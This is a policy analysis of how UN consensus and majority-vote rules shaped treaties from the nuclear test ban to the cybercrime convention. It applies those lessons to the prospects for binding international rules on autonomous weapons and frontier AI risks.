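The verb in the group's mandate has returned to its 2021 wording, but its object is now more definite. The group may now write a complete instrument and must report in 2028. The United States had also asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It got two years, and the instrument could still be binding.

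The campaigners' case rests mainly on the phrase "by consensus". Russia or the United States can veto each sentence of the instrument and then its legal status. The parties could spend two years drafting and end up with voluntary guidelines, or with two competing drafts and no decision. They have used similar words since 2021 without adopting a rule, and the CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003. Diplomats can draft a treaty under a mandate to "elaborate" or to "negotiate", so the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" need not matter in practice. But because Russia insisted on it, Russia can argue in 2027 that the parties considered a mandate to negotiate and did not adopt one.

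The mandate, which runs until 2028, may also discourage talks outside the CCW, though this effect is harder to measure. Reluctant governments can say that the CCW is dealing with the matter and that other talks would duplicate its work. A collapse in November would have made it easier to argue for negotiating elsewhere, as willing states did with landmines and cluster munitions. States can still negotiate elsewhere under the mandate, but undecided governments may prefer to wait for the group's report.

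In the bargaining model, a state that sees no need for new rules has an x of 0 and should reject anything stricter than the status quo. Russia accepted this mandate because it contains no rule and keeps the subject in a forum where Russia has a veto. If the talks had collapsed, other states might have written rules without Russia. That risk may best explain why Russia agreed to anything, and it suggests that the majority could have asked for more by threatening to leave the forum.

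### The same question under a majority vote

Three weeks before the CCW's decision, the Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument covering these weapons, as Løvold reported. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no. In the CCW, which decides by consensus, most of the governments that had voted yes gave up the word "negotiations" because Russia would not accept it.

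The same question rarely goes through both procedures within a month in nearly the same words. Governments' preferences can hardly have changed much in that time, so strict consensus probably caused the loss of "negotiate".

The comparison is weaker when applied to the loss of the word "protocol". The 163 states that voted yes in the Assembly were not voting for binding rules, because the text only asked for "an instrument". The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, which reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva, were not among the five that voted no in New York. Some of the 163 may also have found it easy to vote yes because they expected Russia to stop the negotiations anyway. A CCW vote on a binding protocol would have been closer, though a clear majority had backed the proposal earlier in the week.

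The vote in New York did not bind the CCW's parties, and it had little effect as a threat because the resolution only asked the CCW to act. Russia would have had more to lose by refusing if the Assembly had committed to start its own negotiations should the Review Conference fail. But the sponsors might have lost many votes with such a text, since several states, including the United Kingdom and China, want the subject to stay in the CCW.

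### From weapons to civilian frontier AI

The same procedural problem arises wherever states choose strict consensus. A General Assembly resolution on civilian frontier AI would avoid it because the sponsors could call a vote. A treaty negotiation would face it if its mandate contained the words "by consensus", and a reluctant government is likely to ask for those words at the start, when they look harmless.

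The main argument against new rules on autonomous weapons, that existing law is enough, applies less well to civilian AI. When the United States makes this argument about weapons, it can cite the Geneva Conventions and a long practice of applying them. No comparable body of international law covers the testing of frontier models or requires anyone to report a system that has escaped its operators' control. A government opposed to rules on civilian AI would need other reasons, such as the American objection to centralised control over the technology.

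Governments also have different interests in autonomous weapons and civilian AI. In the weapons talks, states are negotiating limits on their own armed forces, some of them during a war, while rules on civilian AI would mostly apply to companies, which many governments already regulate at home. A system that escaped human control could also harm the country that built it, so that country has its own reason to want safeguards. But governments that expect frontier AI to determine who wins military and economic competition may guard it as closely as a weapon.

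Russia's refusal would matter less for a treaty on frontier AI models than for one on autonomous weapons. Russia is a major military power, so a weapons treaty without it would leave out many of the weapons in use. But the Scientific Panel found that the United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty on frontier models could keep most of its coverage without Russia. Losing the United States would be far more serious, so the American position in Geneva is more relevant to frontier AI than the Russian one.

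The two subjects are also less separate than UN mandates suggest. Varella writes that a few weeks before the March session, the US Department of War pressed Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to change its terms of use. Those terms barred fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. When the company refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk. Varella sees the dispute as part of the background to the American refusal of "human control". According to the Post, US forces also used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

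A safety standard for civilian models could therefore affect armed forces that use the same models, even if the treaty excluded military AI. Defence ministries would want to examine any clause on reliability or human oversight. A testing standard would also need words close to those that disappeared in September, such as "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable".

The expert group's work on definitions could help a frontier AI treaty. Before the closed session, in den Bosch said on the record that the characterisation of autonomous weapons depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. The same choice arises with frontier models. A developer may train a model to write software and find that it can also help someone make a pathogen. A treaty with its scope defined by capability would cover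 that model, but one defined by purpose might not. The group agreed on the broader approach by consensus, with Russia and the United States present, although its report creates no duties.

Turkey said in its statement that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The group had not proposed an inspection system, so this reservation made little difference to the other states. A similar dispute over frontier AI would be worse, because independent testing of a model may depend on access to its inner workings or training data. Governments that want to protect their companies' secrets would then have a much stronger reason to insist on the same exemption.

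## When have blocked or weak UN texts become binding law?

In November 2026 most parties to the CCW wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they accepted a weaker mandate because a single objector could have left them with nothing. In earlier disputes, some governments in that position took the blocked text to the General Assembly and voted on it there. Others chose majority rules, or a forum without the objectors, before talks began. Governments also adopted a weak agreement to protect the ozone layer and tightened it later.

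The table lists the main treaties, with votes in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Treaty | Adopted | Vote | Ratified or joined by | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Sep 1987 | No vote | All UN members | None |
| Nuclear test ban | Sep 1996 | 158–3–5 | 179 (not in force) | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Anti-personnel mines | Sep 1997 | No vote | About 160 | United States, China, Russia, India |
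| Cluster munitions | May 2008 | No vote | About 110 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Arms trade | Apr 2013 | 154–3–23 | More than 110 | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Jul 2017 | 122–1–1 | About 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Cybercrime | Dec 2024 | No vote | 3 (not in force) | United States (unsigned), China and Russia (signed only) |

### Taking a blocked text to the Assembly

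In August 1996, India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by strict consensus. Governments had negotiated the treaty there for more than two years. Graham (2009), a former US arms control official, recounts in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament within a fixed time, but the other negotiators left that demand out of the text.

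India also objected to the article on entry into force. China and Russia, with British support, insisted that the treaty take effect only if India, Pakistan and Israel joined. To avoid singling out those three, the chair of the talks wrote a clause that covered all 44 conference members with nuclear facilities on their territory.

After India blocked the text, the United States asked Mexico, New Zealand and Australia to bring it to the General Assembly because they had sponsored yearly resolutions calling for a test ban. Only Australia agreed. On 10 September, the Assembly adopted the Geneva draft by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). India and Bhutan were among the three opponents. In the debate before the vote, according to the same record, one delegate defended the Assembly's right to act by recalling that it had called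 for these negotiations unanimously for three years.

The vote ended India's veto over the text, but India can still keep the treaty from entering into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states. Nine ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The parties cannot easily relax the requirement because, at China's insistence, the conferences that discuss entry into force have no power to change it.

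China wanted the clause because it would not give up testing for good while India remained free to test. But a treaty that takes effect only when every important state has joined gives each of those states a veto. Thirty years after the vote, the test ban is still not in force, although 179 states have ratified it.

Testing has nevertheless almost stopped. CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring system, counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since 2006. None of the three has signed the treaty.

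The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for exports of conventional weapons, took a similar path, but a way around the consensus rule was planned in advance. Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who presided over the last round of talks, describes them in *Arms Trade Treaty*. In 2009 the Assembly called a conference to negotiate the treaty by consensus. It met in July 2012 and failed when some delegations asked for more time.

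The Assembly then voted 133 to none, with 17 abstentions, to convene a final conference under the same consensus rule, according to the UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2012). This time the resolution also required the conference's president to report the outcome to the Assembly as soon as possible. Woolcott calls this clause an "off-ramp" because it gave delegations a legitimate way to take the text to a vote if consensus failed.

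Woolcott circulated three drafts in March 2013, each stronger than the one before. Under strict consensus, a chair would normally expect to lose provisions as the deadline approached. The option of moving to a vote probably helped Woolcott strengthen the text, since a state that refused every compromise could expect to face a vote within days.

Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty on the last evening of negotiations. Five days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as the UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) records. Adoption required a two-thirds majority, according to DW's *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). The opponents argued that the treaty restricted smaller countries' self-defence too much, and Russia and China abstained, as JURIST's *UN General Assembly approves global arms treaty* (2013) reported.

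In both cases the Assembly voted on a text that diplomats had written under a consensus rule, so the vote saved the treaty but left their earlier concessions in place. The Arms Trade Treaty, for example, requires a government to refuse an export if there is an "overriding risk" of serious harm, but lets that same government assess the risk.

Among the most important exporters, China joined in 2020, seven years after abstaining. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia never signed. There is little evidence that the treaty changed exports. Britain and France, both parties, kept selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen. Woolcott wrote in 2014 that the treaty was already prompting governments to review their export controls for weaknesses.

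### Negotiating without a veto

The parties to the CCW agreed in 1996 to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to complete a ban by the end of 1997. They met in Oslo that September under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. The conference refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

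Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2006. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Neither conference had to vote on the final text. The objectors had mostly stayed away or attended without a veto, so the other governments could reach consensus on a total ban.

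A stricter treaty outside the CCW can also change the bargaining inside it. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a CCW protocol that would have permitted many cluster munitions. The protocol failed because about 50 states, many of which had already accepted the full ban, refused to join consensus on a weaker rule. Strict consensus, which had helped to keep cluster munitions unregulated in 2006, now blocked a text that would have competed with the ban.

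The largest military powers have not joined either treaty, but behaviour changed among the states that did. Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Some of them had large stockpiles and had used mines in war, so the treaty did more than record what they were already doing. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the mine ban. All five are close to Russia, which had never joined.

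Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons went further and negotiated a treaty without any nuclear-armed state taking part. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to call a conference, which adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty or given up its weapons because of it.

The treaty scores close to zero on the earlier calculation, which multiplied strictness by coverage. Its supporters would object that this measure is too narrow, because they wanted to stigmatise nuclear weapons over decades. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* points out that since the pandemic, states have joined about as fast as they once joined the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That comparison covers only the number of members. Unlike the TPNW, the Non-Proliferation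 Treaty had three nuclear powers as parties from the start, though it did not require them to disarm by any date.

### The tax convention without the United States

African governments are using majority votes to bring international tax rules into the UN. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has led the drafting of these rules for decades. In November 2024 the Second Committee approved terms for talks on a framework convention by 125 votes to 9, with 46 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The 2023 vote on the convention had also drawn 125 yes votes, but 48 no votes. Most of the former opponents abstained in 2024, evidently because they expected the talks to go ahead.

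The full Assembly adopted the terms in December by 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2024). The Assembly left the negotiating committee to choose its own decision rule, and that rule became the main dispute at the committee's first meeting in February 2025.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025) records that on the first day of that meeting, the United States said the convention's goals conflicted with its priorities and that it would oppose the outcome, and its delegates walked out. The other governments continued but disagreed over how to make decisions. The African Group wanted a simple majority, while the European Union wanted consensus. Norway and Mexico proposed a two-thirds vote if efforts at consensus failed. France, speaking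 also for the United Kingdom and three other states, proposed that the committee take all its decisions by consensus. The committee rejected this by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions.

It then accepted a compromise without objection, although Japan disassociated itself afterwards. If consensus fails, the two protocols to the convention need a two-thirds majority. For everything else, the decision refers to an Assembly rule that applies ordinary committee procedure, which requires only a simple majority. A minority can therefore block the protocols, which contain the detailed tax rules, more easily than the framework.

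If the 140 states that voted yes or no on the French amendment divided the same way over a protocol, its supporters would have 98 votes and need 94. They could lose four votes to the other side and still win, but not five. They would therefore have to accommodate their least committed supporters, but not their most determined opponent.

Majority voting has not stopped the text from being diluted. Auz followed the August 2026 session for a human rights organisation that wants a strong convention, and reports in *From principles to plumbing* that the drafters had weakened a promise to "develop and implement" measures on taxing the very rich to a promise to "cooperate to enhance" them. Several governments asked for reservations, voluntary funding and consensus decisions after the treaty takes effect. Germany wanted the convention to contain principles but no binding obligations.

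The voting rule also led some states to seek exemptions. The official leading the talks on cross-border services reminded delegates that a majority would decide if consensus failed. According to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), some European delegates then asked for the right to choose which provisions would apply to their existing tax treaties. A state that cannot block a clause will try to avoid being bound by it, so a majority may win strong wording that applies to few of the relationships it was meant to change.

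The absence of the United States matters because many of the largest digital companies are American. The treaty can still be useful without it, since other countries can tax the business those companies do on their territory. But the United States could respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over digital services taxes, so its absence makes joining riskier.

Nobody can yet say whether the convention will change behaviour. The sixth session runs in Nairobi until 10 December 2026, and the committee has three more sessions before it submits its texts in September 2027 (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). The talks have at least continued since the US left. Auz compares them with negotiations on plastics, which collapsed twice over the consensus rule, and with those on business and human rights. The business and human rights talks have produced no agreed text in 11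 sessions since 2015, largely because the home states of the companies concerned disengaged.

### The cybercrime convention

The UN's only global treaty on digital crime began with a Russian resolution that most Western governments opposed. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a convention. It adopted the finished text without a vote on 24 December 2024.

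The decision rule helps explain the change. Russia had proposed a simple majority, but in 2021 the Assembly accepted a Brazilian amendment that required two-thirds for decisions of substance once the chair reported that efforts at consensus had failed. Only 57% of the states voting yes or no in 2019 had supported the talks, so Russia and its supporters could not adopt their preferred treaty alone. Western governments had enough votes to block it but too few to pass their own. Both sides needed support from the many developing countries that wanted practical help investigating online crime.

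Russia wanted a long list of offences, including some based on what people publish. The final convention has a much shorter list, mainly hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. In return, Western governments accepted wide powers to collect and share electronic evidence. In the last days of the talks, Iran forced votes on deleting several human rights safeguards and lost by large margins. The committee then approved the whole text without a vote. Under strict consensus, Iran could have held up the treaty until the other states removed those safeguards.

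Critics think Western governments gave up too much. The treaty's evidence-sharing powers cover any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticism of the government or same-sex relations. A state may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone on grounds such as political opinions or religion, but it doesn't have to. Many of the other safeguards depend on national law. Security researchers also wanted a clear exemption for people who break into systems to find and report flaws, but did not get one. According to CPO Magazine, some critics think the treaty helps authoritarian governments and organised criminals more than anyone else.

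Governments have been quicker to sign the UN cybercrime convention than to ratify it. Seventy-two, from rival camps, signed it at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, Global Initiative reported. The United States did not sign, telling The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". By 1 September 2026 the convention had 81 signatories, including the European Union and Palestine, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Canada and Germany signed that summer. Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified the convention, which needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime.

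All three ratified with reservations. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Combating these abuses is among the convention's least disputed aims, so even a text adopted by consensus can lose important provisions when states join it.

Many Western governments also have less need of the new treaty. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to that older convention as of June 2026, including the United States but not Russia or China. Western negotiators were therefore in a stronger position, because they could accept the failure of the UN talks. Negotiators could also use the older convention as a tested model, including its definitions of most of the main offences.

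### Effects on states that stay outside

The test ban is the best evidence that a treaty can influence states it does not bind. The United States, China and Israel signed but never ratified it, and none of them is known to have tested since 1996. India and Pakistan never signed, but neither has tested since 1998. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, although the treaty has not entered into force. The network is planned to include more than 300 stations that detect earthquakes, sound waves and radioactive particles, so a state that tested in secret would risk exposure whether or not it had joined.

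But other causes can explain much of this restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty existed. France and China last tested in 1996. All four had data from earlier explosions and could increasingly rely on computer simulation. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after their tests. The treaty may therefore have formalized a decision that the main nuclear powers had already made, although it also made it harder to resume testing.

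The restraint on nuclear testing may not last. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. Because the treaty is not in force, inspectors could not visit a suspected test site, and other states would have to rely on remote monitoring and political pressure.

The evidence on landmines and cluster munitions is similarly mixed. The political scientist Adam Bower argues that the mine ban changed what governments outside it regard as acceptable. Between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, the United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, citing the political climate as well as falling orders.

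These restraints weakened when a major war made the weapons more useful. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines the following year. Russia has used both weapons extensively. How governments behave when they believe a weapon would help them win a war is much better evidence of a treaty's influence than their willingness to give up weapons they do not currently need.

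Trade restrictions are a more direct way to influence countries outside a treaty. The parties to the Montreal Protocol banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later banned exports to them. Countries that stayed out therefore lost access to most of the world market for these chemicals, which gave them a reason to join even if they had no objection to the chemicals.

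### How the ozone rules tightened

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set no limits on any chemical. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on most CFC sprays, which several of them had already adopted. The European Community, whose companies had plenty of unused production capacity, preferred a cap on capacity. Each side proposed a rule that required little change from itself, and neither accepted the other's proposal.

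The negotiators agreed to do research and exchange information, and they set a date for further talks. Within weeks, British scientists published measurements of a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The rules for developed countries then changed quickly.

| Year of decision | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| 1985 | None |
| 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by 1998 |
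| 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India, which expected to need far more refrigerators, stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for developing countries' transition, and China and India joined within two years. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol, and states have eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

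The Protocol's entry-into-force clause required 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. This ensured broad coverage while avoiding the test ban's mistake of naming states whose ratification was indispensable.

The parties could also tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without a new ratification. If consensus failed, two-thirds of them could adopt a stricter schedule, if they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The new schedule then bound every party, including those that had voted no. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developed and developing countries. The parties have always adjusted the schedules by consensus in practice, but a reluctant state knew that it could lose a vote.

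Procedure was only part of the reason. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986, when it expected it could sell substitutes. The United States also had a strong interest in acting, because it estimated that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would far exceed the cost.

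### What frontier AI shares with the ozone case

Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies and countries, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the computing power used for it. The countries that create the danger could also suffer from it, as with ozone loss. The Scientific Panel can give governments a common account of the risks, as the Protocol's assessment panels do for ozone.

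AI risks are much harder to measure, however. Scientists can measure ozone, and they can detect a banned chemical in the air without the producer's cooperation. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had risen since 2012, which pointed to illegal production. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. To detect a dangerous capability in an AI model, outside experts need access to the model, and their tests may still miss it.

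Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant does the same job, so a ban on CFCs cost consumers little. A government that limits the most capable AI may have to give up some of the scientific, commercial or military advantages it hopes to gain. If safer models were equally capable, their developers might support strict rules for the same commercial reasons as DuPont. Until then, each government has to weigh the danger of frontier AI against the danger of falling behind a rival, a concern that played little part in the CFC negotiations.

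Funding and trade measures would also be harder to arrange for AI. Poorer countries joined the Protocol in return for a fund, whereas the $100 million fund for AI disappeared from the Global Digital Compact. The Protocol's parties included the largest producers, so they could threaten outsiders with the loss of a market. A frontier AI coalition without the United States would have to threaten the main supplier of the technology its members want to buy.

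Starting with a weak agreement also takes time. The Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention. If states took as long to adopt their first limit on AI, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle would grow at least sixteenfold in the meantime, even at the slowest rate the Scientific Panel reported.

An AI treaty could copy the Protocol's adjustment clause, so that its parties could change the list of models they test without years of ratification. But if the drafters kept the original condition on consumption and applied it to computing power instead, the United States could, as a party, block every adjustment alone, because it has well over half of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

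## Could binding rules on frontier AI risks pass at the UN?

Binding rules on frontier AI would require the General Assembly to vote to open negotiations, the negotiators to adopt a treaty text, and the states that host frontier developers to join the treaty. The first two steps can be decided by vote, but a vote cannot make a state join.

### From a vote to a treaty

A General Assembly resolution to open negotiations would normally need a simple majority. Opponents could try to raise the requirement to two-thirds by arguing that a text about mass-casualty weapons concerns international peace and security. The Assembly would probably settle that dispute by simple majority too. It did so in 1971, when it voted 59 to 55 against a US proposal to require two-thirds for removing Taiwan's delegation.

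The same resolution would normally contain the negotiating mandate. If the Assembly calls a conference and the mandate sets no decision rule, Article 9 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows two-thirds of the states present and voting to adopt the treaty text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. A minority that wants a veto therefore has to get it into the mandate or persuade two-thirds of the conference to grant it. The Assembly can instead give the work to one of its own committees, as it did with the tax convention, and the committee may follow other rules.

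Sponsors might still offer a consensus rule to attract reluctant powers. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* suggests that such a rule could make the United States and Russia more open to a new UN process on military AI, since either could block an outcome it disliked. Russia said in June 2026 that any dialogue on the subject must be based on consensus. Making the same offer on frontier AI would make the United States more likely to attend, but sponsors could no longer threaten to call a vote.

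Whether a country joins a treaty also depends on its domestic politics. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify one. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the nuclear test ban treaty, although the United States had been the first country to sign it.

### The two-thirds arithmetic

A text wins a two-thirds majority if it gets at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. The table applies this test to recent votes on AI, listing counts as yes, no, abstain.

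| Subject | Votes | Yes share | Two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, Dec 2025 | 118–9–44 | 93% | Yes |
| Military AI, Dec 2025 | 167–5–5 | 97% | Yes |
| Scientific Panel's members, Feb 2026 | 117–2–2 | 98% | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, autumn 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | 97% | Yes |
| Russian draft on civilian AI, Nov 2026 (committee) | 79–57–47 | 58% | No |

With 57 states against it, the Russian draft needed 114 yes votes, 35 more than it received. About three-quarters of the 47 states that abstained would have had to vote yes to make up the difference. Fewer opponents would have had to change their votes. The draft would have passed by 91 to 45 if 12 of them had voted yes, or by 79 to 39 if 18 had abstained. Sponsors may find abstentions easiest to obtain, because a government can abstain without endorsing the text.

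The vote on the Scientific Panel's members passed 117 to 2, and another 57 states would have had to vote no to bring it below two-thirds. But one of the two opponents was the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and voted no on all five texts in the table. If all 117 supporters joined a treaty on frontier AI without the United States, it would cover at most about a quarter of that computing power.

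These votes could overstate or understate support for binding rules on frontier risks. The vote on the Russian draft probably understates it, since many governments objected to the draft's sponsor or procedure. The Panel vote probably overstates it, because the Panel only gives advice, and a government that welcomes advice may still refuse a duty to test models. Four of the five texts were recommendations, which commit a state to little, and the fifth was an appointment.

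### The proposals of autumn 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report. The framework would include:

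- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he did not ask for a treaty. The next day he told the Security Council that states should urgently negotiate "a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI he again asked only for a framework with independent oversight, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor would have to press states to meet the deadline.

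The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" a week later. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

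Burnham wants to agree the compact through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the most important governments would take part in the talks. But it also works by consensus and usually produces political declarations. The British announcement does not specify the compact's legal form. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

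The Paris Call of 9 November is already finished, and the Government of the Netherlands reproduces the text in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It lists the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States took part in the talks but did not sign, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

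The signatories named risks that the Assembly's civilian texts had left out, including loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence also includes the qualifier "as appropriate". On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

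CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call was too weak, and the text sets no common limits on risk. Its negotiators used the same qualifiers as UN diplomats, even though they did not need approval from 193 states and could proceed without the American and Chinese governments. This is evidence that the UN's consensus rule is not the only reason commitments get diluted. The negotiators did need companies to sign, which may explain some of the wording.

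Campaigners want firmer limits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA helped to organise in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. That deadline is a few weeks away, and governments have not agreed on such limits. *Say No To Reckless AI*, by the related campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, includes a declaration that would prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The declaration also opposes systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

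Some heads of government have moved towards the campaigners' position. In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the campaigning Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions. A resolution sponsored by 20 governments would still need many more votes to pass.

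### What the United States and China say

President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In February an American delegate had objected to the Scientific Panel "with sovereignty in mind", according to UN records. The United States also stayed away from the Assembly's informal talks on military AI in June. Earlier in the year it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, after which the Commission could meet only informally.

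The United States may be objecting partly to the UN itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, and Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected a separate series of summits on military AI as firmly as it rejects a UN role. But the United States has not offered to accept binding limits on frontier models in another forum.

China's stated position is more supportive of the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping AI under human control, and discussing an international AI institution within the UN. The initiative's principles create no legal duties. China also supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and a new UN process on military AI. At the June talks, it accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

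This support might not hold if the rules required inspections. Chatham House, a British research institute, judges that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's training process or its confidential weights, the numbers that determine how the trained model behaves. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to accept an international agreement because it can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses. But an agreement could also restrain Chinese developers, a possible incentive that this argument leaves out.

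### Five possible commitments

The forecasts in the next table are inferences from earlier votes, draft texts and public statements. No government has voted on any of these rules as a treaty clause. The adoption column assumes a two-thirds voting rule.

| Commitment | Opening talks | Adopting a text | US and China joining | Likely dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Likely | Likely | China possible; US unlikely at the UN | No fixed deadline; military exemption |
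| Shared risk assessment | Likely | Likely | China possible; US unlikely | Each state decides what is too sensitive to share |
| Testing before release | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely | Developers choose the tests |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Likely | Likely | Possible in a separate agreement | A principle without checks |
| Ban on uncontrollable systems | Possible | Uncertain | Unlikely | "Appropriate" human oversight |

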